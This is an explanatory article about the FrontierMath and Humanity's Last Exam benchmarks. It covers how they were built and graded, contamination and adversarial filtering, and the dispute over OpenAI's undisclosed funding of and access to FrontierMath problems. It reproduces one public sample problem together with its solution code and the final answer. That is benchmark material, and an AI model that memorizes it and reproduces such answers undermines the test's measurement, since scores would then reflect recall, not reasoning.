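# FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the dispute over safety-linked groups that build hard AI tests

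## The two tests and the groups that built them

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are two sets of very hard questions that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mathematics problems, in November 2024. The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects.

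Both nonprofits are safety-linked, meaning their mission, money or staff come largely from efforts to reduce AI risks. The most visible users of their tests have been developers, the companies that build leading models. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it cited a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. According to the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, that score led at least one observer to expect o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both OpenAI and Google have included Humanity's Last Exam results in reports on their models, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and owned most of its problems, which Epoch AI did not disclose at first. Critics say such tests give developers advertising and a target to tune their models toward,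 but do little to warn anyone else. Defenders say the public needs hard measurements it can trust, even if developers also find them useful.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. A familiar example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Leading models came to score above 90% on it, and after that people could learn little from a gap of one or two points between them. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them.

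*Contamination* is a model's exposure to test questions or answers before or during the test. If someone posts a question and its solution on a forum and the page ends up in a developer's training data, the model can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. A model with web access could also find the solution during the test. The usual defence is a *held-out set*, a batch of problems whose answers, and sometimes wording, are hidden from developers. If a model answers 60% of an exam's public questions but only 35% of equally hard private ones, contamination is the first thing to suspect.

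A *scaffold* is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts, retries and budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The scaffold listed in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) for a separate collection of unsolved mathematics problems has a Python tool, a command line, web search and one million tokens of output. These choices can change a score substantially. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI's small model o3-mini reached 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries per problem and 32% with a Python tool. A score is therefore hard to compare with others without a description of its scaffold.

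### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI required every problem to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have encountered it before. It worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes how other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. A second review of a random subsample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, but later audits found a much higher rate. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and some take days.

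Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four tiers of problems. The first three run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. A revision in June 2026 removed some faulty problems, leaving 295 and 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4 are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the rest. That leaves 41 scored problems in Tier 4, each worth about 2.4 percentage points.

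A model gets each problem along with the type of answer that Epoch AI expects, such as a whole number or a symbolic expression. It can think in text and run Python code, with a limit of 30 seconds for each run. It then submits a Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and returns the solution. A script runs the function and compares the result with the known solution. A match earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing, so there is no penalty for guessing. Each attempt may use at most 1,000,000 tokens, including both what the model reads and what it writes, and a model that reaches 660,000 must submit in its next message.

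One example, rated "medium-low" in difficulty, is among the five sample problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems*. It concerns lists of four matrices, A₁ to A₄. Each matrix is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers that transforms a space of 1,000 dimensions. Applying any of the four twice must change nothing. Of the six possible pairs, three (1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 3) must obey a more complicated rule, and the other three must give the same result when applied in either order. The problem asks how many different lists exist, counting two lists as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

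The first step is to recognise that the matrices follow the same rules as swaps of neighbours in a row of five objects. There are four such swaps. Doing one twice changes nothing, two that share no object can happen in either order, and two that share an object obey the complicated rule. Each list of matrices is therefore a copy, inside the 1,000-dimensional space, of all the ways to rearrange five objects. Mathematicians call such a copy a representation of the group S₅. A standard theorem shows that every representation splits into indivisible blocks. For five objects there are seven kinds of block, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

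The remaining problem is to count the ways coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6 can add up to 1,000, if the 1s, 4s and 5s each come in two colours. A model that has got this far could submit the following.

```
def answer():
    ways = [1] + [0] * 1000
    for size in (1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6):
        for total in range(size, 1001):
            ways[total] += ways[total - size]
    return ways[1000]
```

The script runs the function, gets 625243878951, matches it to the number in the answer key and awards the point. It would also award the point to a function that contained only that number, because the reasoning behind an answer doesn't affect the score.

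This takes little effort and is objective, but it also makes the score depend on the problem's exact wording. In the printed problem, the rule for matrices i and j depends on whether 3j − i is a positive multiple of 5. For i = 1 and j = 2 the result is 5, so the complicated rule applies. For i = 2 and j = 1 the result is 1, so, read literally, the problem also requires the same two matrices to give the same product in either order. Together, the two rules make A₁ and A₂ equal. By the same argument all four matrices are equal, which leaves 1,001 different lists instead of 625 billion. Epoch AI's solution plainly counts each pair only once, and most mathematicians would guess that this was the intent, but a solver who took the text literally and answered 1,001 would get zero.

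Epoch AI also tried to make the problems "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. The easiest sample problem shows the kind of shortcut it wanted to prevent. It asks how many solutions the equation x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 has, up to scaling, in a finite number system with 5¹⁸ elements, which is far too many to try one by one. In the systems with 5, 25 and 125 elements, a computer finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions, always one more than the size of the system. Extending that pattern gives 5¹⁸ + 1, which is too low by 6 × 5⁹, or 11,718,750. A mathematician can derive the correct answer from the three small cases by using a deep theorem about such counts.

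Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models on FrontierMath at its launch, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, even with a Python tool and ample time. The best models then scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older mathematics benchmarks.

### How Humanity's Last Exam works

Humanity's Last Exam began as a contest. Scale AI published its call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024), on September 16, 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's version gave experts until November 1 to enter. The prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. The organizers strongly encouraged question writers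 to have doctoral-level training or at least five years in a technical job. As a rule of thumb, they said a question was probably too easy if a random undergraduate could understand what it was asking.

Each question needed one short answer that other experts would accept and that a quick web search would not turn up. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Bible are closed, according to recent research on medieval pronunciation. The organizers refused questions about virology and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. The ban kept hazardous material out of a public file, but it also means the exam does not directly test knowledge in the fields where people worry most about misuse.

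According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the submission system then put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and to two other OpenAI models if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

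Human reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed the questions in two rounds. In the first, each question got one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second, the organizers and trained reviewers picked the best questions. Reviewers could skip checking a solution if it would take more than about five minutes and judge only whether the question fitted the guidelines, which partly explains the errors that outside experts later found. The pool shrank from 13,000 to 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions, according to the journal version, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. After release, the organizers paid for error reports, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that search tools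 could answer easily. They also keep a private set of questions to detect models that have memorized the public ones.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the public exam, and biology and medicine come next with 11%. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require an exact answer. Around 14% include an image.

The grading differs from FrontierMath's because an answer like "a [4+2] cycloaddition" can be written in many acceptable ways, so a script cannot just test for equality. A second AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the final answer from the response and judges whether it agrees with the answer key. Phan and colleagues instruct this judge to allow small numerical differences, and not to solve the problem itself or argue for another answer. Each model under test also has to state its confidence as a percentage. Phan and colleagues use these percentages to compute a calibration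 error, which measures how far stated confidence departs from actual accuracy. At launch this error was above 70% for every model, because the models were usually confident in answers that were wrong.

| Model | Did its answers help select the questions? | Accuracy in the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
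| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The filter lowered these numbers. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 expert questions. It reliably answers 300 and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each of the others right, so it answers about 370 correctly, or 37%. If every question it got right is removed and it is tested again on the remaining 630, it scores about 10%. The model and the experts who wrote the questions are the same, but the filter has removed the questions the model could reliably answer and left only those it can get right by luck.

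The contest's figures suggest that the effect was large, since fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that the models got wrong. Some attempts must have been reworkings of earlier ones, because the organizers encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The figures therefore don't show that the models could answer four-fifths of what experts asked. Still, a model could score 3% on the finished exam and much higher on the questions that people first thought of. The prizes also gave contributors a reason to look for whatever the models happened to be bad at.

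The filter does not explain everything in the table. Grok 2 had no part in the selection and still scored only 3.0%, presumably because questions that four or more strong models get wrong tend to be hard for other models of the same generation. Comparisons over time are a harder problem. A new model with the same general ability as o1 but different weaknesses would have an advantage on this exam, because the organizers removed the questions that o1 could answer but not the ones that only the new model could. Some of the early rise in scores may therefore reflect the fact that new models were not used in the filter. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small movements near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also present the scores as showing a significant gap between models and experts. The evidence for that claim is thinner, since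 they report no score for human experts sitting the same exam.

Besiroglu and colleagues describe no comparable filter for FrontierMath. Contributors aimed for difficulty and reviewers rated it, but a problem could be included without particular models having failed it. The 2% figure from November 2024 is therefore a cleaner measure of what models could do on such problems.

### Missions, money and stated purposes

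The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit whose stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI. Outside the field, it is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of the center's main early funders was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that has financed a large share of the work on AI risk. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is a senior author of Humanity's Last Exam. He was also the lead author of MMLU, an earlier benchmark that AI developers widely adopted and their models then saturated.

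Epoch AI is a less obvious case. In *Funders*, it calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world and reports that its staff disagree. It does not lobby or recommend policies. It accepts that some of its projects may speed up AI development, and it names FrontierMath among those that may help advance the state of the art. It justifies this by saying that the main purpose of each project is to improve public understanding of where AI is going.

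Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, and it publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's donations on that list total about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donors with stated amounts gave about $2.2 million in total. Several of them are also well known in the AI-risk world, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving had already given Epoch AI about $13.2 million when FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, and it granted a further $70,000 for improvements to the benchmark in March 2025.

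Epoch AI is "safety-linked" through its funders, and the Center for AI Safety through both its funders and its mission. The difference matters when critics accuse a group of betraying its cause, because Epoch AI never committed to slowing AI down. People who work at a grant-funded group also may not share the funder's motives. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI who is listed first on the FrontierMath announcement, later left to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments and benchmarks for AI development. Epoch AI also does contract work for developers, and lists Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as clients, as well as OpenAI. It does not disclose the amounts of these contracts.

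Both groups publicly stated the purpose of their tests. The Center for AI Safety told prospective question writers that "Humanity must maintain a good understanding of the capabilities of AI systems", and that existing tests had become too easy for this purpose. In the paper that followed, Phan and colleagues said they hoped to give scientists and policymakers "a common reference point" for discussing the direction of AI development, its possible risks and the governance it might need. They wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do independent research. The first version of the paper presented the exam as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. The journal version of January 2026 dropped that claim and used the initials HLE in place of the full name.

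Epoch AI had a narrower aim. Besiroglu and colleagues described FrontierMath as a step toward "evaluating whether AI systems possess research-level mathematical reasoning capabilities", and promised to publish regular evaluations as "a standardized measure of progress". Their announcement invited mathematicians and AI researchers to help improve the benchmark, and did not mention risk, safety or policymakers.

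## What OpenAI paid for, and when Epoch AI said so

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on November 7, 2024, without naming the company that had paid for it. OpenAI's name first appeared on December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3. The public didn't learn until the second half of January 2025 that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. The contract is not public, so almost everything known about the deal comes from statements that people at Epoch AI made after others had complained, and those statements are not all consistent.

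### From the pilot to the November paper

Before OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Nat Friedman, a technology investor who once ran the software company GitHub, paid for a pilot, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published around January 23, 2025. Someone who advised on the pilot later recalled that the early problems were at the level of school olympiads, and that their advice prompted the push for research-level ones.

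Epoch AI approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which contributed money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. Scientific American reported that in September 2024 Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, for the project. He became its lead mathematician.

According to meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong who later brought the sponsorship to wide attention there, problem writers signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss their problems by email or use shared online tools such as Overleaf or Colab for them. These precautions protected against contamination, but they also encouraged people to believe that no AI company would have the problems. In November 2024 the news site Ars Technica reported that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies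 couldn't train against them.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and says it asked for it before the November announcement. OpenAI had evidently not given permission by November 7, and Epoch AI published the paper anyway. The paper's first four versions do not mention OpenAI. Epoch AI has not explained why permission took another six weeks, or whether it considered holding the paper back.

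### The acknowledgment, the complaint and the apology

The fifth version of the paper appeared on December 20, about seven hours before OpenAI's video stream announcing o3. Meemi worked this out from the timestamps, having first guessed that the update came after the announcement. The new version added one sentence about the sponsor, which The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes in full: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, also thanked OpenAI on Twitter that day.

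"Support" could mean money, advice or free use of OpenAI's models. Readers could not tell from the sentence that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and held the solutions. Those facts mattered more than the money for judging o3's score, because a company with the answers to a test has opportunities that other developers lack.

In a LessWrong post in mid-January 2025, meemi accused Epoch AI of hiding OpenAI's funding until the day of the o3 announcement, and of leaving the mathematicians uninformed even after that. Meemi also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and was using them for validation, which means checking models during development. Meemi thought that before contributors decided whether to take part, they should have known their work might help a developer.

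Besiroglu replied in the same discussion and apologized. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), he wrote that Epoch AI could not disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3 and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added, "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had verbally promised not to train on them.

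Fortune soon covered the dispute. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of claims about human-level AI, who accused OpenAI of staging the o3 presentation to make the company look closer to such AI than it was. Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangement with Epoch AI, the competitive advantage it had gained, and any direct or indirect training on the material. OpenAI had not yet told Fortune whether it had used its access in training o3.

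About two days later, Epoch AI published its clarification, which explained who owned the problems and who could see them. This was part of what Marcus had asked for. Epoch AI did not publish the contract or the price.

### Ownership, access and the promise not to train

Epoch AI describes the 300 problems as commissioned work, and OpenAI owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's model on them and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions or answers to anyone else.

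Under these terms, OpenAI's researchers can run the FrontierMath problems themselves as often as they like, for example to compare two versions of a model. Google's researchers have to let Epoch AI run the test and send them a score. The adviser to the pilot confirmed that Epoch AI was not giving the questions to other developers, such as xAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has no veto over results, so Epoch AI can publish a poor score for an OpenAI model or a better one for a competitor's.

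The promise about training was much weaker than the terms on ownership. It was verbal and, as Besiroglu described it, covered only the use of the materials in model training. A company could keep such a promise and still optimize against the benchmark by running it on ten versions of a model and continuing with the one that did best. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, raised the similar possibility that OpenAI might use the problems to check a separate model that grades each step of another model's reasoning. The post did not claim that OpenAI had done this, only that a verbal promise about training left room for it.

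Several readers urged Besiroglu to get the promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that a written version would not be very reassuring either, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it, and developers sometimes train on data without noticing. That is true, but a written promise would have given Epoch AI a much clearer case for breach of contract if an employee later revealed a violation. Epoch AI's clarification covered ownership, access and permissions point by point but did not mention the training promise.

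Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher quoted by meemi, wrote that OpenAI "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". This goes further than the verbal promise, because it also rules out optimizing against the benchmark. McAleese said he was extremely confident of it because OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. He also denied that OpenAI had trained on data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it.

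Meemi accepted that, if this was right, it had been wrong and misleading to spread the rumor about validation. The timing also supports McAleese's statement, because meemi estimated that work on the dataset began around September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use it before December. Still, the statement is one employee's word about two models, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it. It doesn't cover any model that OpenAI built later, when it had the problems from the start. Meemi expected OpenAI to use the problems in that later work.

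Epoch AI gave the most exact figures on access in 2026, when it tested a newer OpenAI model. The table is based on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and leaves out the twelve public problems. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Problem statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
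| Solutions Epoch AI holds back | 53 | 20 |

OpenAI therefore had 94% of the private problem statements and 78% of the solutions. No other developer had any of them. These counts predate the June 2026 revision.

OpenAI has every question in Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark, but Epoch AI withheld the answers to 53 of them. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI could simply pay mathematicians to solve such problems. His objection does not apply to 20 of the Tier 4 problems, because Epoch AI withheld the questions as well as the answers. Those problems are therefore the stronger safeguard, though there are only 20 of them.

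### Where the accounts conflict

In his apology, Besiroglu blamed the contract for Epoch AI's silence. A few days later, Epoch AI admitted in its clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

The two can be reconciled if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but left it free to mention an unnamed AI company. Besiroglu's apology fits this reading, because he said that Epoch AI had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab, though not systematically and without naming the lab. But the clarification changed who was to blame. Meyer had reported that, according to the apology, OpenAI's contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. After the clarification, the contract explained only why Epoch AI had not named OpenAI. By Epoch AI's own account, nothing in the contract had prevented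 it from giving every contributor the same partial warning that it gave to some.

A mathematician who wanted nothing to do with any AI company could have declined because of that warning. It would have been less useful to someone willing to take a developer's money but opposed to one developer having exclusive access. Epoch AI did not say whether it could have told contributors that the unnamed sponsor would own their problems and see the solutions.

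Epoch AI's conduct in the month after December 20 is harder to excuse, because by then it had permission to name OpenAI and had done so in the paper. According to meemi, it still did not write to the contributors. Nor did it tell the public about ownership and access, although both bore on a score that was being widely discussed. Epoch AI acknowledged in January that it hadn't clarified these points in December, but gave no reason. It may have held back because OpenAI had approved only a brief acknowledgment. Besiroglu had written that the contract also covered the fact of OpenAI's data access. The texts of the contract and the permission would settle this, but neither is public.

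The descriptions of the held-out set conflict more directly. On December 20, according to meemi, Besiroglu said on Twitter that the set was independently funded. In his January apology, he described an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", implying that it was ready for use. In the same few days, Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was "currently developing" the set. He added that he personally believed o3's score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

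The clarification supported Glazer. Epoch AI was still "finalizing" a set of 50 problems. It also turned out that OpenAI would own these problems and receive their statements, so the set would be neither unseen nor independently owned. The wording was still confusing, because the summary at the top states that OpenAI has the statements and solutions "except for a 50-question holdout set". A reader who stopped there would conclude that OpenAI had neither for those 50, and the correct version came several paragraphs later.

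Romer, who compared some of these statements, read the confusion as an attempt to hide the truth, but the evidence fits carelessness at least as well. Glazer publicly contradicted his own associate director within days, which would be odd if the organization had agreed on a false story. Besiroglu may have described a plan as if it were finished. But the mistakes all made o3's score look better protected than it was. When OpenAI announced the score, and for at least a month afterwards, there was no finished held-out set that anyone could have used to check it.

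Epoch AI did later complete the set, withholding 53 solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, slightly more than the 50 it had promised. The claim of independent funding remains unexplained. Epoch AI wrote in the clarification that OpenAI owned the held-out problems because it had commissioned them, which is hard to reconcile with someone else having paid for them.

### What the contributors knew

Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, provided the most widely reported evidence about the contributors. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, she said that six mathematicians who had worked on FrontierMath had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access to it.

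The six were a small share of the contributors, who numbered more than 60 according to Epoch AI and about 100 according to meemi. Hong did not name the six, and unhappy contributors may have been more willing to talk to her. Her claim is still easy to believe, because Epoch AI had not publicly disclosed the exclusive access at that point and later conceded that many contributors were unaware of the details. Her evidence doesn't establish whether the six were also unaware that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI told some mathematicians about AI company funding, and even they would have been surprised to learn about the exclusive access.

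Another contributor, a mathematician, wrote in the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that it had been clear from the start, "reading between the lines", that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. They thought the project struck a worse balance between making AI safer and making it more capable than their other research did, and drafted an email to withdraw. They never sent it, and in hindsight thought staying had been right.

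This comment gives Epoch AI's defenders some support, since at least one contributor worked out the essentials and took part anyway. But it also shows that the sponsor's identity mattered to that contributor, who nearly left over a guess. A colleague who was worse at guessing, or who trusted the secrecy rules more, would have had to decide whether to take part without knowing who the sponsor was.

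Meemi said it was "definitely true" that some contributors would have refused if they had known an AI company was the sponsor, but could not say how many, and no one has published a survey of the contributors. Meemi also pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by grants than they would from OpenAI. If so, some contributors may have accepted less than they would have if they had known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's job postings offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, which is modest pay for work at this level.

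Some commenters suspected that Epoch AI had deliberately kept quiet to avoid scaring contributors away. Meemi, who had started the controversy, was more cautious. Epoch AI had around 20 employees, and those who recruited mathematicians may not have been in the meetings with OpenAI, or may not have thought about how contributors would react. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. Epoch AI is responsible either way, since it was the only party that dealt with both OpenAI and the mathematicians.

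Many critics did not object to the money. In the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one reader saw no problem with a safety organization taking a developer's funding, as long as it didn't claim otherwise. The post's author agreed and asked for more transparency. On LessWrong, another reader didn't mind the payment or even OpenAI's access to the solutions, and objected only to the concealment, because it would make Epoch AI harder to trust in future.

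This seems to be the strongest version of the complaint. A contributor who knows the terms can refuse, ask for more money or accept, and a reader who knows them can discount the score. Concealing OpenAI's access did more harm than concealing its payment, because the public generally expects somebody to pay for a benchmark, but people had specific reasons to think that no developer held the answers to this one. One LessWrong commenter still considered the undisclosed funding relatively minor, but came to see it as serious that Epoch AI had presented FrontierMath as closed to every developer when one had access.

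Other critics would have objected even to a fully disclosed arrangement, because they believed that giving a developer a hard test to run at will speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

### Promises and later conduct

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised that from then on it would make sure contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and would publicly disclose sponsorship and access without waiting to be asked. It also said it was contacting existing contributors individually.

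Anyone can check the public promise, and Epoch AI has largely kept it. It now publishes details that readers did not have in December 2024. Its main FrontierMath page carries a notice of OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its results page for the hardest problems, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a statement on conflicts of interest. When Epoch AI reported GPT-5.4's record, it included the full breakdown of access in the same post and gave separate scores for the problems that OpenAI held and those it did not.

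Epoch AI also lists its engagements with developers. The three for OpenAI are the original development of FrontierMath in 2024 and 2025, a 2026 data audit of the benchmark, and a 2026 verifier for a newer project, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Google DeepMind is listed for a joint report, model evaluations in 2025, and a 2026 test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. xAI is listed for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. The list has gaps, since Epoch AI may leave out engagements under $30,000. Friedman's pilot money is also missing, possibly because it was too small for the list of donations.

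OpenAI owns the commissioned problems, but Epoch AI could still run a competitor's system on the benchmark in its work for Google DeepMind. This is some evidence that Epoch AI accurately described its right under the original contract to test any model.

xAI's commission provides a better test of editorial independence. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* opens with the fact that xAI ordered the report. A note near the top adds that Epoch AI received payment and kept full editorial control. Some of the findings were good for the client. Grok 4 scored 88% on a combination of three school mathematics competitions, against 85% for the previous best models.

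The evaluator called some of xAI's performance charts misleading because they included results in which Grok 4 could run Python code on competitions designed for pencil and paper. One such problem is to count the ordered triples of positive whole numbers, none above 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program solves it easily, but no model had solved it without one. xAI had also graded its own model's proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad without explaining much about its method, although the evaluator noted that this was common among developers. Grok 4 scored 12% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, or 21% with a prompt that xAI suggested, all from partial credit.

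So Epoch AI was able to publish criticism of a company that was paying it, but it is harder to know how often it does so. The evaluator also wrote that the faults in the charts did not undermine the overall conclusions, and an outsider can't tell whether the criticism would have been stronger if the company hadn't been a client. Epoch AI says it prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, for instance when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Any unpublished work for a developer would be harder for outsiders to see.

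Whether Epoch AI kept its promise to contributors is harder to verify, because it would normally do so in private emails and agreements. It recruited for Tier 4 in 2025, after the apology. According to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025), the first requests offered money for a particular kind of problem, and many mathematicians either dismissed them as not credible or had no interest in the money. Epoch AI then organized a symposium, advertised it on social media and sometimes asked applicants to interview with Glazer and submit a sample problem. By that time, anyone who searched for FrontierMath online could have learned about OpenAI's role, so recruits were better protected than those of 2024, whatever Epoch AI told them.

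### The terms for Open Problems

Epoch AI changed its approach most clearly with FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved mathematics problems. A grant from the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot, which had 14 problems. Epoch AI launched the full project in July 2026. It says it developed the collection independently and is the sole owner.

The format removes much of what caused trouble in 2024. Epoch AI publishes the problems, so no developer can have special access to the questions. There is no answer key to leak, because nobody knows the answers. Instead, each problem has a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial has that symmetry, but no mathematician has found one that does.

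The verifiers are the part that Epoch AI keeps private and sells. When it announced the pilot, Epoch AI promised to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". It said the fees would help pay for more problems, which it needs because solved problems leave the collection. A buyer that solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the result. Anyone without a verifier can email a solution, and Epoch AI will do its best to check it promptly.

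These terms are better than those for the original benchmark. Google would have needed OpenAI's written permission to obtain the problems under the old contract, but it can get the verifiers just by paying. The practical difference was still small in July 2026, when OpenAI was the only buyer. It could check unlimited proposed solutions on its own computers, while every other developer had to go through Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed this in the project's FAQ. It hasn't published the price, so outsiders cannot confirm that every buyer gets the same terms or tell whether the fee would deter a university group.

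### How much of Epoch AI's money comes from developers

Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch AI lists eight engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic across all years, and these would have to average $2.8 million each to match that grant. That is unlikely, since the work includes a "small pilot" and a few model evaluations. At the end of 2026, Epoch AI could therefore probably lose all its developer clients and carry on, which makes Coefficient Giving the more obvious source of any financial influence on its conclusions.

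That grant is little evidence about 2024, though, when Epoch AI agreed to OpenAI's terms. The amount OpenAI paid is not public. During the dispute, one reader used Epoch AI's job postings to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. The postings advertised a project lead at $200,000 a year for about seven months, and up to $1,000 per problem for a benchmark of about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned only 300 problems, and at those rates the fees for them would be between $90,000 and $300,000, so the top of the estimate may be too high. But OpenAI may have paid more than the benchmark cost to make. Epoch AI says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidize its partners, and puts any profit into its public research.

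Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's largest supporter, has only one grant on the list for 2024, worth $4.1 million. OpenAI provided about half that amount if it paid $2 million, or about a tenth if it paid $400,000. A young organization might accept a secrecy clause for $2 million because it could not afford to lose the contract. If the payment was $400,000, a better explanation might be that Epoch AI badly wanted the benchmark or didn't think hard enough about the clause. Besiroglu's remark that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder is consistent with both explanations.

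Epoch AI discloses that it also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It argues that any gains would help it continue its work in scenarios where that work matters most. It does not publish the size of these holdings.

Besides money, developers can offer publicity and early access to their models. Epoch AI argued in its clarification that working with industry sponsors makes a benchmark more influential, and FrontierMath became much better known when OpenAI included it in the o3 announcement. Epoch AI could report GPT-5.4's record promptly because it had access to the model before release. A developer that disliked Epoch AI's results could deny it early access to the next model, and a list of payments would not show that loss.

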